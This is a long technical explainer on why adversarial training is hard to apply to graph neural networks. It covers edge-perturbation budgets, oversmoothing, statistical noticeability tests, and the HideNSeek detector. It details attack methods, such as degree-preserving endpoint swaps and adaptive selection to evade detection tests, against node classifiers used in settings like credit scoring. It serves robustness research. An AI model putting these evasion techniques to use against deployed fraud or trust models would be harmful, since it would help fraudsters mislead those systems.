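# Why adversarial training is hard to apply to graphs: edge budgets and oversmoothing

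## Graph neural networks, adversarial training and the claim that they do not fit

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. At each step, a program looks for the small change to the input that most increases the current model's error, and the model then learns from the changed input. The method has a long record of success with images, but its record with graphs is shorter and poorer. A graph consists of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes, and it can represent friendships, bank transfers or citations between papers. An attacker can try to mislead a graph model by inserting or deleting a few edges, without changing any node's description. This kind of change is called an edge perturbation.

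Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AN-GCN*, argue that adversarial training is unsuitable for graphs for two reasons. First, edge perturbations have no natural limit comparable to the requirement that changes to an image be too small to see. Second, the standard graph network blends information from neighbouring nodes, so it cannot easily adapt to every feasible change without becoming less useful. Whether they are right depends on the network, the attack and the training objective.

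### How a graph convolutional network classifies nodes

Node classification is the task of predicting a label for each node of a graph when only a few nodes come with labels. A common test case is Cora, a network of scientific papers. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used a version with 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven classes, one per topic. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for each paper and 1,433 columns, which record the words that the paper contains. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $A_{ij}=1$ if a citation links papers $i$ and $j$, and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of citations, so $A$ is symmetric, and an edge perturbation flips $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$ together. They trained with the labels of 20 papers per class, 140 in all, and measured accuracy on 1,000 other papers.

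A graph neural network (GNN) computes each node's output from the node's own features and those of the nodes linked to it. The standard one is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling introduced. One layer of it has the formula

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the current representation of every node, one per row, and starts out as $X$. $\tilde{A}=A+I$ is the adjacency matrix with a link added from each node to itself, so that a node's own features count too. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's degree, which is its number of links, including the link to itself. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

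The layer does two things. It replaces each node's representation $h_i$ with a weighted average over the node and its neighbours,

$$h_i' = \sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\,\tilde{d}_j}},$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours and $\tilde{d}_i$ the degree of node $i$. ("Average" is slightly loose, since the weights add up to exactly one only in special cases, such as when a node and its neighbours all have the same degree.) Then it multiplies the result by $W^{(l)}$, which is the same for all nodes, and applies $\sigma$. Training can change only this second, learned transformation. The averaging follows from $A$ alone, so a GCN has no setting by which it could learn to give a suspicious edge less weight.

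One added edge can change a paper's representation substantially if the paper has few neighbours. Suppose a paper has three neighbours, each of which also has three. Counting self-links, every degree is four, and the paper and each neighbour enter the average with weight 1/4. An attacker then links the paper to a fourth one on another topic, which already had three links. The new neighbour gets a weight of 1/5, and the weights of the three old neighbours fall to about 0.22 each, so almost a fifth of the paper's new representation comes from the wrong topic. If the paper had a hundred neighbours of similar degree, the new neighbour's share would be about one per cent. Cora's papers have about four links on average, so most of them are closer to the three-neighbour case.

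Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers, and on citation networks they got their best results with two or three. Each layer adds information from one step further away, so with two layers a node's prediction also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. An attacker can therefore affect that prediction through edges that do not touch the node. Some of the attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) use this by altering a few other nodes and leaving the target unchanged.

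Averaging over neighbours is useful because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. Papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. A single paper's word list is an incomplete guide to its topic, and pooling it with the lists of related papers fills the gaps. *PairNorm* (Zhao and Akoglu, 2019) describes the averaging as making nodes within the same cluster more similar, which helps as long as clusters and labels coincide. Earlier methods penalised any difference between the predictions for linked nodes. Kipf and Welling wanted a model less tied to the assumption that linked nodes share a label, because an edge can carry information other than similarity. On citation networks, though, edges mostly indicate similarity.

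Kipf and Welling compared their GCN with a network that has the same kind of layers but no averaging and therefore sees only $X$, which shows how much the edges contribute. On Cora, the GCN classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly and the network without the graph 55.1%. On two other citation networks, the figures were 70.3% and 46.5% (Citeseer) and 79.0% and 71.4% (Pubmed). *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) has a similar comparison, in which a two-layer network without the graph reached 55.9%, a one-layer GCN 70.8% and a two-layer GCN 79.8%. Ignoring the edges is a very simple defence, because it makes a model immune to edge perturbations, but in Kipf and Welling's experiment it would have lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on Cora and by fewer than eight on Pubmed.

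### Attacks on edges and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. The idea comes from work on image classifiers. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) treats attacks on edges as the counterpart for graphs, and adds that even random rewiring of edges can cause substantial errors. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) give credit scoring as a motive for attacks: if a model trusts people who have creditworthy contacts, a fraudster can easily acquire such contacts on a social network.

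Dai and colleagues also expressed the attack as an optimisation problem. Given a classifier $f$, a graph $G$ and a node $c$ with true label $y$, the attacker looks for a changed graph $\tilde{G}$ such that $f(\tilde{G},c)\neq y$, where $G$ and $\tilde{G}$ must be equivalent for the purpose of classifying $c$ correctly. The problem needs this condition because otherwise the attacker could change the facts about the node until the supposedly wrong answer was right. A person can confirm that a changed picture still has the same label by looking at it, and most of the difficulty with graphs comes from the lack of an equally easy check.

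In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph on which a trained model makes predictions, and the model's weights stay fixed, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker changes the graph from which the model learns. Dai and colleagues studied evasion. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) summarises their set-up, in which the classifier has learned from the clean graph and the attacker may then change $m$ edges to alter its prediction for one victim node. *How Robust Are Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noise?* (2019) notes that Zügner and colleagues also considered the effect of retraining the model on the changed graph. Adversarial training, in the form discussed here, is a defence against evasion.

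Its objective is a minimum over a maximum. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write it for node classification as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde{G}\in\mathcal{B}(G)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\ y_i\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of labelled nodes, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction $f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i$ for node $i$ departs from its label $y_i$. The perturbation set $\mathcal{B}(G)$ contains every changed graph the attacker may choose. It may have a global budget, which caps the number of edge changes in the whole graph, a local budget, which caps the number at each node, or both. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause with the current weights, and the outer minimum is over the weights, to make that worst-case loss as small as possible.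 Nobody can solve this exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice training alternates between attacking the current model and updating the weights on the resulting graph.

On images, the program changes the pixels of each training picture in the direction that raises the loss, usually in several small steps, and keeps every pixel within a fixed small distance of its original value. It then updates the weights on the altered pictures. Each picture can be altered separately, but the nodes of a graph share their edges, so the program has to find a single altered graph that maximizes the total loss over all the labelled nodes. This is why the maximum in the formula stands outside the sum.

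The objective is only of interest when the perturbation set $\mathcal{B}(G)$ lies between two extremes. If $\mathcal{B}(G)$ contains only $G$, the formula describes ordinary training. If it contains every possible graph on the same nodes, it includes the graph with no edges, on which a GNN can use only each node's own features. The GNN's worst case can then be no better than that of a good network that ignores the edges, so the objective favours a model that does not use the graph.

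Researchers test GNNs in either a transductive or an inductive setting. In the transductive setting, the training graph includes the test nodes with their features and edges but without their labels, as in Kipf and Welling's experiments on Cora. In the inductive setting, the test nodes join the graph after training, as new papers join a citation network. The setting matters for robustness because a model in the transductive setting is trained on the clean version of the graph that the attacker will later change, and can do well by memorizing it. According to Gosch and colleagues, all earlier work on adversarial training for GNNs used the transductive setting.

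### The argument of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues published their paper online in May 2022 in the *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, and it appeared in print in January 2024. The argument against adversarial training takes up one paragraph of the introduction. It helps to motivate their own proposal, AN-GCN, a network that classifies nodes without reading the edges. The steps are these:

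1. Adversarial training is very effective for images and text, but malicious perturbations of graphs have no boundary, because graphs have a more complex structure.
2. Dai and colleagues and Zügner and colleagues did set upper bounds on the perturbations, but such bounds are "nonintuitive".
3. With images, the attacker has to keep to changes that the naked eye cannot see. This greatly reduces the range of feasible changes and gives adversarial training a strong constraint.
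4. GCNs suffer from oversmoothing, which keeps the properties of adjacent nodes consistent. For this step they cite Zhao and Akoglu.
5. It is therefore difficult to adapt a GCN to all feasible perturbations without compromising its usefulness, and the nonintuitive upper bound is to blame.

The bounds in step 2 differ in kind. Dai and colleagues cap the number of changed edges and confine the changes to pairs of nodes a few steps apart. Zügner and colleagues require the attack to preserve the graph's degree distribution (how many nodes have one edge, how many have two, and so on) and the pattern of which features occur together. *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), a survey, calls "unnoticeable" the most important of their constraints. Liu and colleagues do not define "nonintuitive", but presumably they mean that a number of edges, unlike a change of colour, does not correspond to anything a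 person can perceive.

Liu and colleagues leave much of the move from step 4 to step 5 unexplained. Oversmoothing, as Zhao and Akoglu use the word, happens when a network applies many rounds of averaging and nodes from different clusters become hard to tell apart. Liu and colleagues instead describe neighbours becoming consistent with each other, which happens after a single layer and is the reason a GCN beats a network without the graph. Read charitably, their argument may be that a GCN gains its accuracy by relying on neighbours, that an attacker exploits this by inserting edges, and that a GCN that learned to withstand every insertion would have to stop using neighbours and so lose the gain. That is a reasonable conjecture, but it concerns ordinary, useful smoothing. The preprint, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), makes the same argument in nearly the same words and cites three papers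 on oversmoothing where the published version cites one.

The method that Liu and colleagues criticise also differs from the min-max objective. They describe adversarial training as trying to adapt a model to all possible perturbations, through a game between two neural networks. The min-max objective needs no second network, and it covers only the graphs in the perturbation set. If that set is small, a model's inability to withstand "all feasible" changes does not mean that the training failed.

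The paper reports no experiment that tests the claim. Its experiments measure how often its own attack succeeds, check the theorem behind AN-GCN, and compare AN-GCN with other networks. None of them involves training a GCN against edge perturbations and measuring its accuracy. The nearest thing to evidence is an attack on a defended model, in which 72.8% of 1,000 target nodes ended up in the class the attacker wanted. The published version credits the defence to DeepRobust, a software platform that offers both attacks and defences. For the same figure, the preprint's introduction cites a robust variant of the GCN that represents nodes by Gaussian distributions to absorb adversarial changes. Neither version identifies the defence as adversarial training. The attack also penalises the number of edge changes but sets no fixed cap on it, so the result does not measure what a model can withstand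 within a stated budget.

Liu and colleagues' argument is untested but could still be right, and they were not alone in their low opinion of the method. A year after their paper went online, Gosch and colleagues also wrote that adversarial training was not yet an established defence against edge perturbations. They instead blamed the transductive setting and networks with too little freedom to adjust how they combine information from neighbours. Liu and colleagues' argument contains several claims that could be true or false independently, so deciding between these explanations requires checking each claim separately.

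One argument that adversarial training does not fit graph neural networks is that edge perturbations have no principled bound. There is a literal limit, since the 2,708 nodes in the Cora dataset form 3,665,278 pairs and an attacker can at most flip them all. But any cap well below that number is arbitrary, the argument goes, because no fact about perception singles it out. The argument would fail if something other than perception could justify a cap, such as evidence about how many changes a node can undergo before its correct label changes.

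Another argument is that the attacker has too many options to search, but adversarial training needs only one damaging graph at each step. Liu and colleagues only hint at the argument when they remark that invisibility reduces the range of feasible changes to an image. Dai and colleagues state more explicitly that the number of candidate edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, and that gradient methods for pixels do not carry over directly because an edge is either present or absent. On Cora, there are about 6.7 trillion ways to choose just two node pairs to flip, but images also have too many altered versions to enumerate. Adversarial training therefore depends on whether a computationally practical attack finds changes that are close to the worst.

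The claimed conflict with smoothing is about accuracy, so it can be settled by training a network against edge perturbations of a stated size and measuring how well it classifies nodes on the clean graph and under attack. The result may depend on the network. A GCN uses a fixed averaging rule, but Gosch and colleagues also trained networks that learn how much weight to give to near and distant neighbours. If those networks resist attack and stay accurate where a GCN does not, the obstacle that Liu and colleagues describe comes from the GCN rather than from adversarial training on graphs.

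## Why graphs have no equivalent of an invisible change

Edge perturbations have an upper limit because a graph has a finite number of node pairs, although Liu and colleagues suggest they are unbounded. But graphs offer no principled way to choose a smaller limit, whereas for images it can be based on what the human eye can detect.

### Pixels and edges

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually stay within a norm ball, the set of pictures in which every pixel value $x'_i$ lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its original value $x_i$:

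$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

Pixel values are close to continuous, so $\varepsilon$ can be very small. Somebody has to choose it, but anyone can check that choice by looking at a few altered pictures to see whether the changes are visible.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, the 2018 paper that introduced the Nettack attack, gives two reasons why it is much harder to check that a change is unnoticeable in a graph than in an image. Graph structure is discrete, so changes can't be made arbitrarily small, and large graphs are hard to inspect by eye.

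The smallest possible change is one whole edge. *PEANUT* (2026) describes an attack that connects artificial nodes to a graph. On small graphs, a budget of 1% can amount to less than one edge, so the attack gives each artificial node at least one edge regardless of the budget.

A whole edge is also a large change for many nodes. Deleting one of a paper's two links removes half of its neighbourhood. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) observe in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that most nodes in real-world graphs have few links, so even a tight cap lets an attacker cut a significant number of them off from their original neighbours. On Cora, 262 deletions could isolate 131 papers with two links each. The same number of deletions, spread over a few papers with hundreds of links, might not change any prediction.

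Some researchers have tried visual inspection anyway. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) calls changes to 5% of Cora's links unnoticeable, partly because drawings of the original and altered graphs look very similar. But in a drawing with thousands of crossing lines, almost any few hundred new ones would be hard to see, whether or not they mattered. The paper also reports the graph's density (the share of node pairs with a link) to three decimals, and this figure stays at 0.001 even after changes to 10% of the links.

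The difference is easy to see in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025), which attacks graphs whose nodes carry written text by changing both the text and the edges. It evaluates the altered text partly through human ratings. For the altered edges, it has no human ratings and instead compares summary statistics of the graph before and after the attack.

Even for images, the norm ball is only a proxy for what people see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by far more than $\varepsilon$, although a viewer would hardly notice. The ball can also be so large that it includes pictures whose content has changed. Gosch and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues (2020) on image classifiers whose predictions stay the same despite such changes. Image bounds are therefore inexact, but images still have an advantage because people can easily spot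 a wrong bound by looking at the pictures.

### The size of the perturbation set

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, count 5,278 edges in Cora, slightly fewer than the 5,429 links that Kipf and Welling report. If an attacker may change 5% of that number, rounded down to 263, Cora's 3,665,278 pairs of papers allow this many graphs with exactly 263 changes:

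$$\binom{3{,}665{,}278}{263} \approx 10^{1{,}202.5}.$$

Also counting graphs with fewer changes adds less than 0.01% to the total. Nearly all the changes are insertions, because only about one pair of nodes in 700 has an edge to delete.

A small picture has far more altered versions than the Cora graph, so the number of altered graphs does not explain why graphs are harder than images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can move by up to eight brightness levels in either direction, there are $17^{3{,}072}$ versions, or about $10^{3{,}780}$. A person can look at a sample of these and confirm that they all still show a cat, but cannot tell from a sample of the altered graphs whether the attacker should have had 26 changes, 263 or 2,630.

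### Tests on the degrees

Besides keeping to a numerical budget, Nettack has to preserve the graph's degree distribution, on the grounds that two networks with very different degree distributions are easy to tell apart. In many real networks this distribution resembles a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. The test estimates the exponent as

$$\alpha_G \approx 1 + |D_G| \left[\sum_{d_i \in D_G} \log \frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1},$$

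where $D_G$ is the list of all degrees in $G$ that are at least $d_{\min}$. It then compares two hypotheses: that the degrees of the original graph $G$ and the altered graph $\tilde G$ follow one power law, or that each graph follows its own. If $L(D)$ is the log-likelihood of a list of degrees under the power law fitted to it, the test statistic is

$$\Lambda(G,\tilde G) = 2\left[L(D_G) + L(D_{\tilde G}) - L(D_G \cup D_{\tilde G})\right].$$

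$\Lambda$ is close to zero when one power law fits both lists about as well as two do. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* accepts only changes that keep $\Lambda$ below about 0.004. A conventional test at the 5% level would reject a single law only above 3.84, nearly a thousand times as much. Two independent samples from the same power law would exceed the paper's threshold 95% of the time. The threshold is this low because a person who suspects manipulation would rather investigate many unaltered graphs than miss a manipulated one.

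The threshold is less strict than it sounds, however, because the altered graph shares almost all of its edges with the original and so is not an independent sample. The two lists of degrees are nearly identical from the start. $\Lambda$ also depends only on how many degrees there are and on the sum of their logarithms, so a program can update it after each edge change without going through the graph again. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) uses the same constraint in Metattack, an attack on the training graph.

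A counterexample from Gosch and colleagues shows how much such a rule can miss. Suppose an attacker deletes two edges, one between papers $a$ and $b$ and the other between papers $c$ and $d$, and links $a$ to $d$ and $c$ to $b$ instead. Every paper still has as many edges as before, so $\Lambda$ is exactly zero. If $a$ and $b$ are about neural networks and $c$ and $d$ are about genetic algorithms, the attacker has replaced two edges within topics with two edges between topics. The attacker can replace every original edge this way without changing the degree distribution.

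Each swap takes four edge changes, so a budget of 263 allows 65 swaps. The budget prevents the complete rewiring, and the degree test does nothing to stop this attack. The test can therefore supplement a numerical cap but cannot replace it.

### Tests on clustering and homophily

Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021), in *Structack*, used a test that does not assume a power law, the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If $F_G(x)$ is the share of nodes in $G$ with degree at most $x$, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two graphs:

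$$D = \max_x |F_G(x) - F_{\tilde G}(x)|.$$

They applied the test to the degrees and the local clustering coefficients. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked. They called an attack unnoticeable if neither test found a significant difference at the 5% level.

For two lists of $n$ values each, the usual approximation puts the threshold for $D$ at $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. The version of Cora that Hussain and colleagues used has 2,485 nodes, which gives a threshold of about 0.039. A changed graph therefore fails the degree test only when a net total of about 96 nodes have crossed the same degree. One version of their own attack, Structack, inserts edges between the nodes with the fewest links. At a rate of 1%, it adds 50 edges and gives 100 nodes one more link. If all 100 had a single link before, the graph just fails the test. At 0.75%, the attack changes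 only 76 nodes and should pass. In their experiments, 0.75% was the highest rate at which this version went unnoticed on Cora.

Hussain and colleagues tried 13 rates between 0.1% and 20% of the edges. The table gives the highest rate at which each of four attacks passed both tests. PGD uses the model's gradients to choose edges. The Structack column is for the version that selects nodes by degree and links those with the lowest Katz similarity, which is based on the number and length of paths between two nodes.

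| Graph | Nodes | Random insertion | PGD | Metattack | Structack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 1% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 2.5% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Cora | 2,485 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 1% | 0.75% |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 2.5% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 0.5% | 0.4% | did not finish | 0.3% |

These limits have little to do with how much an attack lowers accuracy. At a rate of 5% on Cora, random insertion fails the tests and PGD passes them, so a perturbation set based on the tests would exclude random insertion and admit PGD. Yet a GCN had an accuracy of 83.4% when trained on the clean graph, 80.6% when trained on the graph altered by random insertion, and 75.2% when trained on the one altered by PGD.

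The limits also depend on the size of the graph. With more nodes, a statistical test can detect a smaller difference, so PGD could change 366 edges on Citeseer without failing the test, but failed with 221 on the much larger Pubmed. Yet one more wrong link matters about as much to a paper with three links in a large network as in a small one, because a GNN's prediction for a node depends mostly on a few nearby edges, while the test assesses the whole distribution.

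Clustering coefficients help against large-scale endpoint swapping, because random swaps destroy triangles. But a careful attacker can keep every degree and clustering coefficient unchanged by choosing swaps where neither deleted edge belongs to a triangle and neither new edge completes one.

Tests on degrees and clustering ignore what the nodes are about. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, proposed to look at how similar each node is to its neighbours. Since an attacker may not know the labels, they defined homophily through the features:

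$$s_u = \cos\left(x_u,\ \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\right).$$

Here $x_u$ is the feature vector of node $u$, $d_u$ is its degree, and the cosine is 1 if the node's features point in the same direction as the combined features of its neighbours. An attack is unnoticeable in this sense if it shifts the distribution of $s_u$ over the nodes by no more than a chosen distance. Jo and colleagues measure this distance with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

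Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who adds new nodes and freely chooses their features. Optimising those features for damage makes the new nodes increasingly unlike their targets, so a defence that deletes links between dissimilar nodes can remove them. In their comparison, attacks that only changed existing nodes and edges shifted homophily relatively little. The check is therefore weaker against edge perturbations, where the attacker adds no features that could reveal the attack.

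*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) supports this. Its attack also adds nodes, but they are real users taken from other graphs, with their features unchanged. Homophily did not fall significantly, and for most of the models tested, larger attack budgets raised it. No attacked graph had lower homophily than the lowest-scoring training graph, so a simple homophily cut-off would not have detected any of them. Attackers who choose the features can aim for the same result. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) describes an attack that keeps the homophily distribution close to the original.

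### Attacks designed to pass the tests

The PGD and Metattack results in the table come from attacks that were not designed to pass the tests. Jo and colleagues also developed an adaptive attack for the case where the attacker knows which test the defender uses. To make $\Delta$ changes, it first runs an ordinary attack with a larger budget to produce a pool of damaging edges. It then picks $\Delta$ edges from the pool one at a time, always choosing the edge that keeps the noticeability score lowest.

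They ran this on Cora with PGD as the ordinary attack and a pool four times the size of the budget, at attack rates from 4% to 20% of the original edges. The four scores came from the likelihood-ratio test on degrees and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on degrees, clustering coefficients and homophily. The adaptive attack lowered the scores by 64% to 100%, and three of the four by at least 97%. Its effect on accuracy shrank by at most two percentage points. Against the clustering test and the likelihood-ratio test, the attack became more damaging, although the second step doesn't consider damage.

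This is probably because damaging edges are plentiful. An attacker who needs 200 of them and has 800 to choose from can pick those whose effects on the degree distribution cancel out. Adversarial training looks for the worst graph in the perturbation set, so a test could exclude nearly all of the $10^{1{,}202}$ graphs and still leave the worst case almost unchanged, as long as a few damaging graphs pass.

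In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues drew from a pool equal to 20% of Cora's edges and found that the scores of the four tests stayed close to zero until the attack rate reached 5% to 12%, depending on the test. None of the tests showed a significant difference at the 5% level until the rate was above 10%, which is more than 527 changed edges. Attacks in this literature often use a budget of 5%, a size at which these tests would not restrict an adaptive attacker.

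Jo and colleagues used the conventional significance level for the likelihood-ratio test, whereas the 2018 paper set a far lower threshold for the same statistic. Their second experiment therefore does not show that an attacker could change 10% of the edges under the original rule. The endpoint swap does satisfy that rule, because it leaves the statistic at exactly zero. The adaptive attack was a greedy search through a limited pool, so a more thorough search might find graphs that are even harder to detect.

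### HideNSeek, a learned measure of noticeability

Jo and colleagues concluded that fixed rules are too easy to circumvent, and proposed HideNSeek, a measure that learns what the edges of a particular graph normally look like. It uses a neural network, LEO, to score how likely each pair of nodes is to have been linked in the original graph. LEO combines three scores: one from an ordinary GNN, one from a GNN that works on a graph it has inferred itself, and one from the direct similarity of the two nodes. It learns how to weight these scores for each pair.

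LEO trains on the attacked graph without labels showing which edges the attacker added. It uses the existing edges as positive examples and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs of nodes as negative ones. Some of the positive examples are attack edges, so in each round of training LEO leaves out the existing edges with the lowest scores.

HideNSeek then measures how well LEO's scores separate original edges from attack edges, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen original edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen attack edge. A value of 0.5 means LEO does no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. The higher the value, the more noticeable the attack. Because the AUROC compares pairs of edges rather than whole distributions, a few strange edges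 among thousands of ordinary ones can still produce a high value.

Jo and colleagues tested LEO on six graphs and five attacks, with an attack rate of 10%. It separated attack edges from original ones better than all eleven alternatives in 23 of the 28 graph-attack combinations they could run. On Cora, its AUROC ranged from 0.874 against PGD to 0.941 against Structack. Some of this performance comes from a simple signal, the cosine similarity of two papers' word lists, which reached between 0.80 and 0.84 on Cora without any training. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages seldom share a label, cosine similarity was no better than guessing, while LEO's AUROC stayed above 0.92 against the four attacks that could run there.

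An AUROC of 0.874 is high for a classifier, but it means that an attack edge looks more plausible, on average, than about 13% of the original edges, or roughly 665 real citations on Cora. Someone who checked the edges from most to least suspicious would have to go through that many real citations, on average, before reaching a given attack edge.

HideNSeek was also harder to circumvent than the older measures. Jo and colleagues plotted noticeability against the accuracy of the attacked model, once for ordinary PGD and once for an adaptive attacker. They then measured what share of the area under the curve the adaptive attacker could remove. On every graph, this share was lower for HideNSeek than for the four older measures. On LastFMAsia, a social network, it was 85% lower than for the next-best measure. HideNSeek also gave raised scores at an attack rate of 2%, where the others mostly stayed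 near zero. But the adaptive attacker could only choose the order in which to add edges that PGD had already selected. An attacker who searched for new edges to evade LEO would be a harder test.

### Noticeability as a limit for adversarial training

A noticeability measure $U$ could in principle define the perturbation set for training:

$$\mathcal{B}(G) = \{\tilde G : \tilde G \text{ has at most } \Delta \text{ edge changes and } U(\tilde G \mid G) \le \delta\}.$$

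Jo and colleagues define the attacker's problem with these two constraints. They used LEO to delete suspicious edges from an attacked graph before a model learned from it, which raised the accuracy of three kinds of GNN, including two designed to be robust. They did not use HideNSeek to limit adversarial training.

The computation LEO requires is one obstacle to using it in training. The likelihood-ratio test takes a constant amount of work per edge change, but LEO has to learn afresh from each attacked graph, and its computation grows with the square of the number of features, which is 1,433 on Cora. Adversarial training produces a new attacked graph at every step and considers many candidate edges for each. A faster version could train LEO once on the clean graph and keep it fixed, but the attack would then have a fixed rule to work around, which is the weakness that a learned measure was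 meant to remove.

A hard limit can also make the search for an attack fail. Chen and colleagues found that cutting every link that violated their homophily condition would remove all the links the attacker had added. They therefore added homophily to the attacker's objective as a bonus with an adjustable weight, so that the search favoured links that were both plausible and damaging. Adversarial training could do the same, but its perturbation set would no longer have a definite boundary.

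HideNSeek also cannot measure attacks that only delete edges, because by definition it compares original edges with inserted ones. Training would need a separate cap on deletions.

Choosing $\delta$ raises the original problem again, since an AUROC limit of 0.6 needs as much justification as a limit of 263 edges. The limit would be justified if the defender actually ran a detector and removed whatever it flagged. The model would then need to withstand only the changes that the detector missed, and $\delta$ would follow from how many false alarms the defender could tolerate. Without such a detector, there is no reason to leave noticeable attacks out of training, because nothing would filter them out. Even a perfect detector of suspicious edges could not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same, because two plausible new citations can change the topic that a paper with two links most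 likely belongs to.

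## How edge changes are counted, capped and searched during training

Tests of noticeability hardly restrict an adaptive attacker, so researchers who train networks against edge perturbations define the perturbation set mainly by counting edges. In an undirected graph, the number of edge changes is

$$\sum_{i<j} |\tilde A_{ij}-A_{ij}|.$$

The sum covers only pairs with $i<j$ because every edge appears twice in the adjacency matrix, as $A_{ij}$ and as $A_{ji}$. The global budget caps this sum at $\Delta$. The local budget caps the number of changes at node $i$, $\sum_j |\tilde A_{ij}-A_{ij}|$, at $\Delta_i$. Each edge change uses one unit of the global budget and one unit of the local budget at each of its two ends.

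### Budgets for attacks on one node

Dai and colleagues allowed at most $m$ edge changes, and a new edge could only link nodes at most $b$ steps apart in the original graph. If a paper in Cora has three neighbours, each of which also has three neighbours, then at most six papers are two steps away from it. With $b=2$, the attacker can add edges from it only to those six, compared with 2,704 papers without the distance limit. Papers two steps apart often share a topic, so linking it to many of the six would do little damage.

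Limits on edge changes stand in for the requirement that the changes must not affect the correct answer. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reports that Dai and colleagues let the attacker delete only one edge in a financial transaction network with 2.5 million nodes. One edge is the smallest possible budget, so it can't be too large, but results under it reveal little about what an attacker who can change more edges could do.

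If the target $v$ has $d_v$ links, Nettack allows the attacker $d_v+2$ changes. Scaling the budget this way makes targets more similar in difficulty, because each new edge has less influence on a node with many neighbours. But the attacker can always delete all of the target's original links and still add two wrong ones. The budget therefore reflects how hard it is to mislead the network better than it reflects how much a paper's links can change before its topic changes.

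### Budgets as a share of all edges

Later attacks try to mislead a network about many nodes at once, and their budgets are usually a percentage of the graph's edges. Metattack's usual budget is 5%. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) also allowed changes to 5% of the existing edges and gave no reason for the number.

They did give a reason for recommending a 10% budget for adversarial training: it is important to keep accuracy on the original graph. They trained GCNs on Cora with budgets from 5% to 20%. The error on the original graph was 18.1% after ordinary training, 19.0% with a 10% budget and 21.3% with a 20% budget. So they chose the budget to limit the defender's loss of accuracy, and it may not match how many edges an attacker can change.

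The same percentage can also mean different numbers of changes. Gosch and colleagues calculate the budget from the links of the targeted nodes only. If $T$ is the set of targets and $\varepsilon$ the chosen percentage, the budget is

$$\Delta = \left\lfloor \varepsilon \sum_{u\in T} \frac{d_u}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

When $T$ contains every node, the sum equals the number of edges. If the targets are instead 1,000 of Cora's papers with an average number of links, a 5% budget is 97 changes by this formula, compared with 263 when calculated from all edges. Geisler and colleagues point out a similar effect in their experiments on arXiv, a citation network with about 170,000 papers. They attacked only the 29% of nodes in the test set but calculated the budget from all edges. They estimate that this made the budget per target about four times as large as on the smaller graphs.

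### Why a global budget is loose at single nodes

An attacker with a budget of 263 edge changes on Cora can spread them evenly or concentrate them, even on a single paper. The changed edges have 526 ends, so an even spread would touch only about one paper in five. With 260 changes, the attacker can instead attach four wrong edges to each of 65 papers. Since the average paper has about four links, about half of a typical target's neighbours would then be wrong. If the attacker links the targets to one another across topics, each new edge harms two of them, so 262 edges are enough to give 131 papers four wrong neighbours each.

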